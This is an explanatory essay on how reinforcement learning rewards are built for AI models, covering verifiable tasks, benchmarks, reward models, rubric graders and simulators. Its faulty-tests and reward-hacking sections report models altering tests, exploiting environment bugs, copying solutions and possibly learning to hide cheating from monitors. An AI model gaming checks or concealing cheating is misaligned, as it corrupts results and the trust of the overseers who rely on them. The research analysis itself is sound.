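Developers publish less about how they train their 2026 models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September, credits pretraining, RL and alignment work without giving amounts. Outsiders can see that models now work for longer. R1 answered single questions, whereas recent models use tools and may work on a problem for most of a day. Patel and AJ expected the longer attempts to slow training, since each round has to wait for its attempts to finish.

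### AlphaEvolve and the single problem

R1 trained on thousands of problems to get better at ones it had never seen. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on one problem at a time and does not need to do well on any others.

A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores its output. A language model receives some of the best programs found so far, with their scores, and proposes changes. The system runs and scores each new version, then adds it to the collection of programs from which it draws examples for the next round. The system searches for better programs without training the language model.

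Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. AlphaEvolve reduced the outer hexagon's side length from the previous best of 3.943 to 3.931. The problem suits the method because an arrangement that shortens the side by only a thousandth still scores better, and the next round can build on it.

In ordinary machine learning, a system has failed if it does well only on the problems it practised on, which developers call overfitting. Overfitting doesn't matter here. As Wei puts it, the training problem and the test problem are the same, and the answer is valuable because nobody had it before. Finding a new arrangement of eleven hexagons is a success even if it doesn't help with arranging twelve. But each new problem needs its own scoring program and a new search, so the method is worth using only when the answer is valuable enough to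 justify them.

### Building an environment

Most paid work has neither exact rules nor an answer key, so developers have to build RL environments where a model can practise it. Each environment contains a task's starting state, the tools the model may use and a program that scores the result.

Developers can find much of the material for coding tasks in public records. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems, was built. SWE-bench is used to test models, but the same method works for training them. Each problem starts from a fault that somebody reported in an open-source project and that the programmers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix. After the model edits the code, a computer runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, to check whether the fault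 is gone. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check whether the model has broken something else.

Office work leaves fewer such records. An environment for bookkeeping might run a copy of an accounting program, filled with invented invoices, on a virtual machine (a simulated computer whose saved state can be reloaded for each attempt). The task could be to record a refund from a supplier. A script then checks that the database has the right amount in the right account and no changes that nobody asked for. Such a script is easy to write for one refund, but it is harder to make it accept every reasonable way of doing the job and nothing else.

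Copies are also more practical than real websites, where Patel and AJ say that obstacles such as captchas and bot protections interrupt practice at irregular intervals. The environment has to respond fast, run for hours without crashing, handle many attempts at once and keep the model from escaping. Most environments run on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, so they need their own machines.

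Much of the cost is expert labour. When OpenAI cleaned up SWE-bench in 2024, it had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. That is about ten expert reviews per usable problem. If a review took half an hour and an engineer cost $100 an hour, reviewing alone would cost roughly $500 per usable problem. Tasks built from scratch would cost more, because these problems had already been written by other people.

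According to Patel and AJ, AI companies hire people with science PhDs to write questions and answers, and recruit them through firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake. Start-ups such as Mechanize sell finished training environments. In September 2025, The Information reported that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This is affordable compared with the price of AI chips, and it pays for ways to check tasks that previously had none. The spending would make less sense if models often failed to learn tasks that can be checked.

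### Testing Wei's prediction

Two sets of mathematics problems test Wei's prediction that, within a few years, AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties he lists.

Epoch AI commissioned the FrontierMath problems, the hardest of which, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers typically spent weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a question whose answer a program can check. According to QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, republished by Sina, Epoch AI thought AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

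| Model | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected |

Astra also solved the only problem no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had found numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

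Part of the rise from 38 to 83 percent came from changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that its June update corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If correct answers to all 19 would have been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 percent on the original test. Some of the errors were probably less serious than that. The rise from 5 to 38 percent came before the update, so the changes don't explain it.

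OpenAI's privileged access is another possible explanation, but results for two of its models count against it. The company funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25 percent of those it had. GPT-5.2 Pro also did better on the unseen problems, whereas memorised solutions would have produced the opposite pattern.

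Somebody had already solved the problems in Tier 4, but FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose ones he considered especially difficult and interesting. To score, a model must write a proof or disproof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved 2 of the 68 with a budget of $300 and 72 hours for each, and that four other models solved none.

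Epoch AI made further, less systematic attempts, which brought Astra's total to 5. The computing for all attempts, including the benchmark run, cost more than $220,000. Astra's results were fairly consistent. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts across most of the remaining conjectures produced no solutions.

By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. The number that OpenAI tried and failed to solve is not public. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper that introduces the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argue that such announcements fall short of a systematic study of what AI can do.

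Some of the failures may be due more to the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean than to the mathematics. A proof that is trivial to check once it is in Lean can still be very hard to translate into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

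A search can use much more computation. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) reports that an unreleased model worked on it for 88 hours, using up to 10,000 agents (copies of the model working on their own) and about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI published a Lean proof for others to verify. People still had a part in the search, as OpenAI's researchers carried ideas between groups of agents, and the company concentrated on this problem after learning that mathematicians were examining similar research.

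So far the evidence favours Wei, and the few years he allowed have not yet passed. The 51 open conjectures do not refute him, partly because his prediction covers only solvable problems, and nobody can tell in advance which conjectures are solvable. They also lack one of his five properties, a graded score, because a proof is either valid or not. His remedy for pass/fail scores is to average over many problems, which doesn't help with a single conjecture.

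His broader claim, that a task is easy to learn in proportion to how easy it is to verify, looks wrong as stated. One counterexample is finding the two large primes that somebody multiplied to make a 600-digit number. A computer can check a guess instantly, yet much of the internet's security relies on nobody being able to find those primes with an ordinary computer. As with the combination lock, wrong guesses give no hint of how close they were. AI has done better with mathematical proofs because a half-finished proof often looks promising to someone who has read enough other proofs, and pretraining supplies that reading.

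### Faulty tests

Wei's law assumes that the checker is accurate. But a checker can reject good work or accept bad work, and the most popular coding tests have done both.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that its engineers had approved in 2024, chosen because the company's o3 model did not reliably solve them. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent), so at least 16 percent of the full set is faulty, even though experts had reviewed every problem three times. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix could fail. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

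OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, yet the company judged about 30 percent of the tasks to be broken. To score 80.3 percent, a model must have passed some of the broken tasks, either because the tests were too lenient or because it guessed or remembered what they required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

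*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15 to 24 percent. Even then, a score of 80.3 percent is close to or above the highest a model could legitimately reach. Faulty tasks do more damage in training than in evaluation, where they distort the score, because training on them makes the model less likely to write correct code or more likely to write whatever a bad test accepts.

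### Reward hacking

Accepting bad work is a more dangerous error than rejecting good work, because RL reinforces whatever scores well, even if the designer wouldn't call it a solution. Suppose a model solves a task legitimately in one attempt out of a thousand, but happens to exploit a flaw in the checker in one out of a hundred. About ten out of every eleven rewarded attempts would then exploit the flaw, and training would mostly teach the model to cheat. Hard tasks are the most vulnerable because legitimate solutions are rare, and they are also the tasks developers most want models to learn.

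Patel and AJ describe an early example in which a robot arm was supposed to place a red block on top of a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. Language models have far more ways to exploit a reward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes altered the tests for its code instead of fixing the code. Anthropic considerably reduced such behaviour in its next generation of models, Claude 4, by using better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring.

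The problem has persisted. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had previously tested with the same set-up. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out.

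| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no attempts for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve those tasks without cheating. METR had to rely on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

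A checker can be built to withstand this kind of pressure. FrontierMath Erdős uses one called Comparator, which is designed on the assumption that any submission may be an attempt to cheat. It runs in a separate container from the model, without network access, and accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the original statement from permitted assumptions. Checks on ordinary software are harder to protect, because a test suite tries only a limited number of inputs, and a program can pass on all of them but fail on others.

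Developers can add a monitor that penalises cheating, but training will still reward any cheating the monitor misses. METR raises this concern about future models, and therefore finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. If a later model is caught cheating much less often, its developers will have to find out whether it is cheating less or has learned to hide it.

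## Tasks that need a judge: human ratings, rubrics and AI graders

A chatbot's answer to a question about a bad headache needs to be accurate, complete and easy to follow. No program can check all of that against an answer key, because two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common. To train a model on such questions, developers have to turn the judgement of a person or another model into a score.

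### Reward models

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a consistent mark out of ten. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore starts with comparisons. A person reads a question and two answers and picks one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually assume that the bigger the difference in quality, the more predictable the choice. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also use:

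chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)/s))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and s is larger when people choose less consistently. When s is 1, an answer has a 50 percent chance of being chosen if the scores are equal, 73 percent if it leads by one point and 95 percent if it leads by three.

A reward model is usually a language model that produces a single number instead of text. Training adjusts its parameters to make the choices that people made as probable as possible. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read, and RL uses these scores as rewards.

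Nearly all the human effort comes at the start. Each comparison takes a person's time and provides at most one bit of information, but once the network is trained, scoring an attempt takes only one run. A fairly small number of human judgements can therefore supply rewards for millions of attempts. OpenAI's InstructGPT used this method to make a model with 1.3 billion adjustable values outperform GPT-3, which had 175 billion (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*).

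### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates its judges' ratings, and policies trained with RL will learn to produce answers that it scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much this harms answer quality. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model instead of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured how the large model's scores changed.

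At first both scores rose. Then the true score began to fall while the small model's score went on rising. For RL, the true score followed this formula:

true score = d × (α − β log d)

The distance d measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α governs the early gains and β governs the later damage, and both depend on the experiment.

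Suppose that α is 1, β is 0.5, and the reward model's score rises by 1.2 for each unit of distance. These values are invented, but Gao and colleagues found that the reward model's score rose in a roughly straight line. The starting model scores zero on both measures.

| Distance d | Reward model's score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 0.98 |
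| 7 | 8.4 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 9.6 | −0.32 |

The true score peaks at a distance of about 2.7. By a distance of 8, the policy is worse than when training began, although the reward model gives it the highest score yet.

Gao and colleagues mostly attribute this fall to the policy's movement away from the kind of answer on which the reward model learned. If the longer answer was always better in the training pairs, for example, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the policy will keep adding text after it has stopped helping. Simple random error in the reward model would only make the true score rise more slowly than the reward model's score, because choosing the highest-scoring answers would pick out some luck along with the quality.

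Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better true scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked no better than ending the training early. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, does not help either. A 2024 follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits such methods.

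Aouad and colleagues worked out how much extra comparisons can help. With M comparisons and a limit K on how far the policy may move (measured as KL), the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Training on comparisons resembles picking the best candidate from a random pool, where the best of a million is only slightly better than the best of a thousand. According to the formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 40 percent. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Developers can also use it to decide when to stop, because letting K grow faster than log M risks over-optimisation.

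In both studies a model replaced the human judges, so neither covers human mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand learned from human ratings to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that matched those raters' judgments perfectly would have rewarded the same trick.

### Rubrics

A comparison records which answer somebody preferred but not why. A rubric spells out the reasons in advance as a list of criteria, and an AI grader decides which of them an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned the result into a reward by a simple formula:

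reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for the headache question has four criteria. The answer should say when a headache is an emergency (essential, weight 1.0), ask about current medicines (important, 0.7), suggest keeping a headache diary (optional, 0.3) and avoid recommending antibiotics (a pitfall, 0.9). An answer that meets every criterion except the one about medicines scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76.

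The real rubrics had 7 to 20 criteria. Language models wrote them from reference answers for about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of scientific ones. The policy answered each question 16 times, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and GRPO used the grades to update the policy.

In one comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others.

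| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Grader uses a rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Grader uses a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Grader uses a rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

For the rubric rows, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. Expert knowledge evidently matters, but a reference answer can supply it, so experts don't have to write the rubric themselves.

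A weakness of the paper's main results is that GPT-4o-mini graded both the practice answers and the final ones, so a model could have improved its score by learning what this grader scores highly. That is a less likely explanation for the results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. Rubric training beat training on plain marks there by up to 7 percent in relative terms, compared with 31 percent on HealthBench.

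AI graders are much cheaper than human experts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the price of GPT-4o-mini as $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and that of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as $3 and $15. If a grader reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500, one judgement costs about $0.0006 with GPT-4o-mini and $0.0135 with Sonnet. Grading 16 answers to each of 20,000 questions would cost roughly $190 with GPT-4o-mini and $4,300 with Sonnet. Paying a doctor $100 an hour to spend five minutes on each answer would cost about $2.7 million.

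### Over-optimisation with AI graders

Training usually needs a grade for every attempt, so developers tend to choose a cheap grader. Yang and colleagues tested how this affects quality. They trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of difficult HealthBench questions. The scores Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72 percent. On science questions, Sonnet's scores fell by more than 21 points from their peak.

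The change in direction is better evidence than the size of the gap between the graders, which may exist only because one is stricter. A grader that was always too strict by the same amount would lower the whole curve without changing where it rises or falls.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected, at regular intervals, the criteria that the training grader had just started to mark as met, and had a panel of three leading models check the answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share of these criteria that all three panel members judged unmet rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine, but with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied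 what was required, or covered the right topic without making the particular claim required.

A better grader helps a good deal, but it can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger grader with the same model before RL. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but nearly three points lower for conciseness and almost one point lower for factual correctness.

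The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing the facts and warnings a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The model learned to write long answers that covered everything, and the number of false claims rose with the length. This explanation rests on correlations. The panel, too, consisted of models, though its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

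Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Yang and colleagues remove a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. On science questions this raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 50.4 to as much as 57.4 percent. The score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak, and the peaks were only slightly higher than without the method. Stopping at the right moment would have gained more.
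- Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find that moment without paying for a panel. They measure how differently the model writes when it can see the rubric and when it can't. This difference shrinks while training is improving the model, and in their runs it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.
- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave graders known biases on purpose, to learn how to spot the exploitation. Models found a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to occur in good answers. An AI agent that reads the training records can look for the point where exploitation begins.
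- *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts.
- Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which the combination did better than either alone. But *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that the way a developer combines several rewards can itself push a model towards the wrong behaviour.

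### Written feedback

Written feedback can give a model much more information than a score can. A comment that identifies the one faulty step in a 50-step solution can provide more than five bits, while a pass or fail grade provides at most one. An explanation of how to fix the step provides even more.

Tayal and colleagues sort the uses of such feedback by when it takes effect. Words can define the task before any attempt, for example when a language model turns a description of the goal into a program that computes the reward. They can correct a single attempt while the model is working on it, without changing the model. They can also serve as training material.

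Training methods differ in how much of a judge's comment they keep. Those that keep the most train the model on the original question, the comment and a revised answer, so that it learns how a criticism leads to a correction. Other methods use the comments only to decide which answers the model should imitate. Process supervision reduces the comments to a score for each step of the reasoning, and a reward model reduces them to a single score for the whole answer. Tayal and colleagues report that scoring each step works substantially better than scoring only the result, but it takes more work because somebody has to judge every step.

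A comment of a few hundred words from an AI critic takes about as much compute as a rubric grade of the same length, plus the compute to write the revised answer. The difficulty is getting correct comments. A model that criticises its own work will miss errors that come from gaps in its knowledge. Having several copies debate the answer doesn't reliably help, because they tend to share the same biases. Separately trained critics do better, and so does feedback from tools, such as the error message from a failed program, but those tools exist mainly where an automatic check was already available. Keeping the full comment is also risky, because a model that learns to follow criticism may follow wrong criticism too.

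### Judging before the consequences

Silver and Sutton object more fundamentally to most of these methods because people judge an output before seeing its results. They call this human prejudgement and argue that it puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what a system can learn. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe by reading it, before anyone has baked the cake. If the expert wrongly believes that an unusual ingredient will ruin the cake, training will teach the system to avoid that ingredient, and no number of further attempts will reveal the mistake.

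They prefer grounded rewards, which come from what happens after the system acts. People can still supply them. Someone who has eaten the cake can say whether it was tasty, and a patient can report whether the headache went away. Exam results, resting heart rate and the measured strength of a new material are also grounded rewards.

The experiments on over-optimisation suggest that a flawed judge does more than limit how good a policy can get, since a policy that trains against it for too long gets worse. This problem is separate from the judge's own misconceptions. More comparisons and better graders bring the reward closer to the judge's opinion, but the misconceptions remain even when the reward matches that opinion exactly. AlphaZero could discover new strategies in chess and Go because the rules determined who had won. If its reward had been a grandmaster's opinion of each move, training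 might well have removed the moves that later changed how people play.

The ceiling depends on how much better people are at judging work than at producing it. A reader who could never write a thriller still notices when one gets dull. If this is typical, the limit is what a rater can recognise, which may be far above what the rater could write. The HealthBench results fit this view, because training on graded attempts beat training on expert answers by a wide margin. They don't show how far it goes, because the learner was a small model that probably knew less than its grader, and the harder case is a learner that knows more.

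### Whether judging is easier than producing

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that judging is much harder than it looks. He disagrees with Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and who, by Wentworth's account, believes that checking a solution is generally easy.

Wentworth's evidence comes from his own house. He expects that if he thoroughly researched any object in it, such as the fridge or the desk chair, he would usually find a flaw that he had never thought to look for and that would have been worth paying extra to fix. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Similarly, an AI system trained on human approval would get better at everything its judges check but gain nothing from improving the rest.

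Wentworth argues that the usual mathematical case for checking being easier than solving doesn't apply to most practical problems, because nobody can write down the check. That case is about NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But Wentworth says he couldn't specify a test for the fridge that best serves his long-term interests, even with unlimited computing power. Likewise, a customer who orders a piece of software may find that stating exactly what it should do is as much work as writing it.

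Readers of the post raised good objections. A buyer only needs a fridge that is worth the money, not the best one, and popular products also have clever features that their owners never notice. Modern economies depend on people buying things they could not make and can only partly judge. A careful reviewer can also send back any work that is too hard to follow. The remaining dispute is largely about how often reviewers are confident and wrong.

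The rubric experiments offer mixed evidence. The graders overlooked false and rambling answers because the rubrics hardly mentioned those faults, as Wentworth would expect. But the same kind of model detected the decline when asked for an overall opinion without the rubric. Experiments like these can't count the flaws that every judge misses, so they provide little evidence of how many there are.

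A partial solution is to reward a second system for finding flaws. Finding a security hole in a large program may take weeks, but an expert can often confirm it quickly once someone has pointed it out. Tayal and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, which found bugs more reliably than earlier methods. A critic makes it easier to prove that work is bad, but finding no flaws doesn't prove that the work is good, because the critic may have missed some.

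Grounded rewards would catch some flaws that nobody thought to look for. A fridge that spoils food, for example, does so whether or not the buyer read the specifications. But an outcome doesn't always show who was responsible for it. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 people who built it did their jobs correctly. When it fails, the person who made one of the connectors can't tell whether that part was at fault. Measured outcomes can also be poor stand-ins for what people want, as when shaking a step counter raises the count without any walking. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine many signals to suit the user's goal and adjust the mixture when the user is dissatisfied. That network would be another learned reward that a policy could over-optimise, although its users would at least be rating results they had experienced.

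Grounded rewards also bring back the feedback delay. A cake is ready in an hour, but another of Silver and Sutton's examples is a system that tries to reduce global warming and is rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide levels. Those levels could take decades to show the effect of a decision, while an expert can give an opinion on the same proposal in an afternoon.

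## Practising in a simulator written from known rules

Testing a cake recipe takes an hour, and a drone that flies into a gate may be damaged beyond repair. A simulator avoids both the wait and the damage. A chess simulator can be perfect, but for a physical machine, engineers work from the laws of mechanics, aerodynamics or electromagnetism, and the resulting simulator is always slightly wrong. A policy can practise in it almost without limit, but must then work in the real world despite the simulator's errors.

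### What a simulator provides

Computers can run many copies of a simulator at once, often faster than real time. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues ran 100 simulated racing drones in parallel and collected 100 million steps of practice in 50 minutes on one workstation (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI gave a robot hand roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice within several months (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). Complicated physics takes longer to compute. Degrave, Felici and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of a plasma simulator in parallel, and training still usually took one to three days (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022).

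Designers can also start each attempt wherever they want. The simulated drones started at a random gate on the track, with roughly the position and speed of a drone that had passed it earlier, so the policy practised the last corner as often as the first. Being able to set the combination lock partway made it easy for the same reason. Crashing a simulated drone also damaged nothing. It only took 5 points off the drone's reward and ended the attempt, so the policy could learn by crashing how close to a gate it could fly.

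A simulator also holds the exact value of every quantity, including those that no sensor on the robot could measure. During training, the drone and the robot hand each had a second neural network that predicted future reward from exact positions and speeds, while the policy received only the noisy estimates it would have to use later. Exact positions also make it easy to score every step. The drone earned reward for each bit of progress towards the next gate, not just for the result of the race.

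### How small errors add up

The standard result on training in an imperfect simulator is the simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces it to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. Suppose that a task has H steps and gives up to one point per step, and that at each step the simulator has a chance ε of moving to a different state from the one the real world would reach. An error can make the points at every later step wrong, and on average about half the steps are still to come, so the simulated score of a given policy can be wrong by about H²ε/2.

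Training can double the damage, because the learner picks the policy with the highest simulated score. That policy may owe its score to the simulator's errors, and the same errors may make a better policy look bad. Compared with the best possible policy, the learner can therefore lose up to about

H²ε

If ε is 0.001, this bound is 10 points out of a possible 100 in a 100-step task. In a 1,000-step task it is 1,000 points out of 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. (Errors in the reward do less harm because they add up only in proportion to H.) *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise describes the loss as growing with the square of the horizon.

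Lobel and Parr show that this simple form is too pessimistic for long tasks, because a run that has already gone astray cannot go astray again. Their exact limit on the error for one policy, when the rewards are right, is

H − (1 − (1−ε)^H) / ε

Doubling the bound, as before, gives a possible loss of 9.6 points at 100 steps and about 735 at 1,000. At about 1,600 steps, the doubled bound equals the most points the policy could earn, so it no longer rules out any loss. The paper's worst case is a world in which the policy earns a point at every step, and a simulator that wrongly includes a small chance of entering a state where it can never earn points again. A simulated hand that drops its cube too easily would be similar.

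Results in practice are often much better than the lemma suggests. It assumes that the simulator could be wrong by ε in every state, but Jiang (2024) points out in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that only errors in the states a policy visits matter. Degrave and colleagues made use of this when they trained a policy in a plasma simulator. They ended any simulated run that reached states where they knew the simulator was unreliable and gave it a large penalty, so the policy learned to avoid those states.

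The lemma also treats a predicted state as either right or wrong. A simulated drone that is a millimetre out of place is as wrong as one at the far end of the track. By this standard, nearly every step of a physical simulator is wrong and ε is close to 1. Jiang explains that training can still work because of smoothness. If being a millimetre out of place hardly changes the reward a policy can expect, small errors do little harm. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for smooth systems, provided small differences between the simulated and the real state do not grow too fast from one step to the next. A controller steering a machine towards a target often keeps such differences small, because it keeps measuring the machine's position and correcting it. A finger reaching for the edge of a cup has less room for error, because a few millimetres can determine whether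 it touches the cup.

### Crossing the gap

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator acts in the world. The survey *World Models* (2026) divides its causes into differences in how things look (lighting, textures, cameras) and how they move (contact, friction, deformation, delays). These differences are a systematic mismatch in Hogarth's sense, so more practice in the same simulator does not help. Engineers have three main remedies and usually combine them.

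**Measuring the real system.** Akkaya and colleagues sent the same series of commands to a real robot hand and a simulated one, and the joints ended up in visibly different positions. In the real fingers, the two outer joints share a tendon and bend one after the other, while in the simulator they moved together. The team added a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers and adjusted the settings until the movements matched more closely, which improved performance considerably. But *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review of research on walking robots, notes that such measurement takes a lot of work, can miss effects that the simulator doesn't model, and goes out of date as parts wear.

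In domain randomisation, the designer trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, hoping that the real world will fall within the range they cover. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes randomising the scene, such as its lighting and backgrounds, from randomising the physics, such as masses and friction.

OpenAI's vision network estimated the orientation of a Rubik's Cube from camera images. When trained without randomisation, it had an error of 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, which made it useless outside the simulator. With randomisation, its error rose to 6.5 degrees on simulated images but fell to 7.8 degrees on real ones.

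Choosing how much to randomise is difficult, because a policy that starts with widely varying physics may never succeed. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice. Training started in a single version of the simulator. The program widened the range of a quantity, such as friction, when the policy did well at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when the policy did badly there. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8). On a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, a policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained with automatic ranges for the same time averaged 13.3 on the real hand, and one trained for much longer averaged 32.

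The policy seems to have used its memory to infer the properties of its environment. In simulated tests, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds and later flips only about 4, and it slowed down again when the researchers wiped its memory. Another network could usually predict from the memory's contents whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

A policy trained with randomisation has to cope with many possible worlds, so it may not be the best one for the real world. *World Translation* (2026) says that randomising gives up some performance, whereas measuring misses whatever the simulator's equations leave out.

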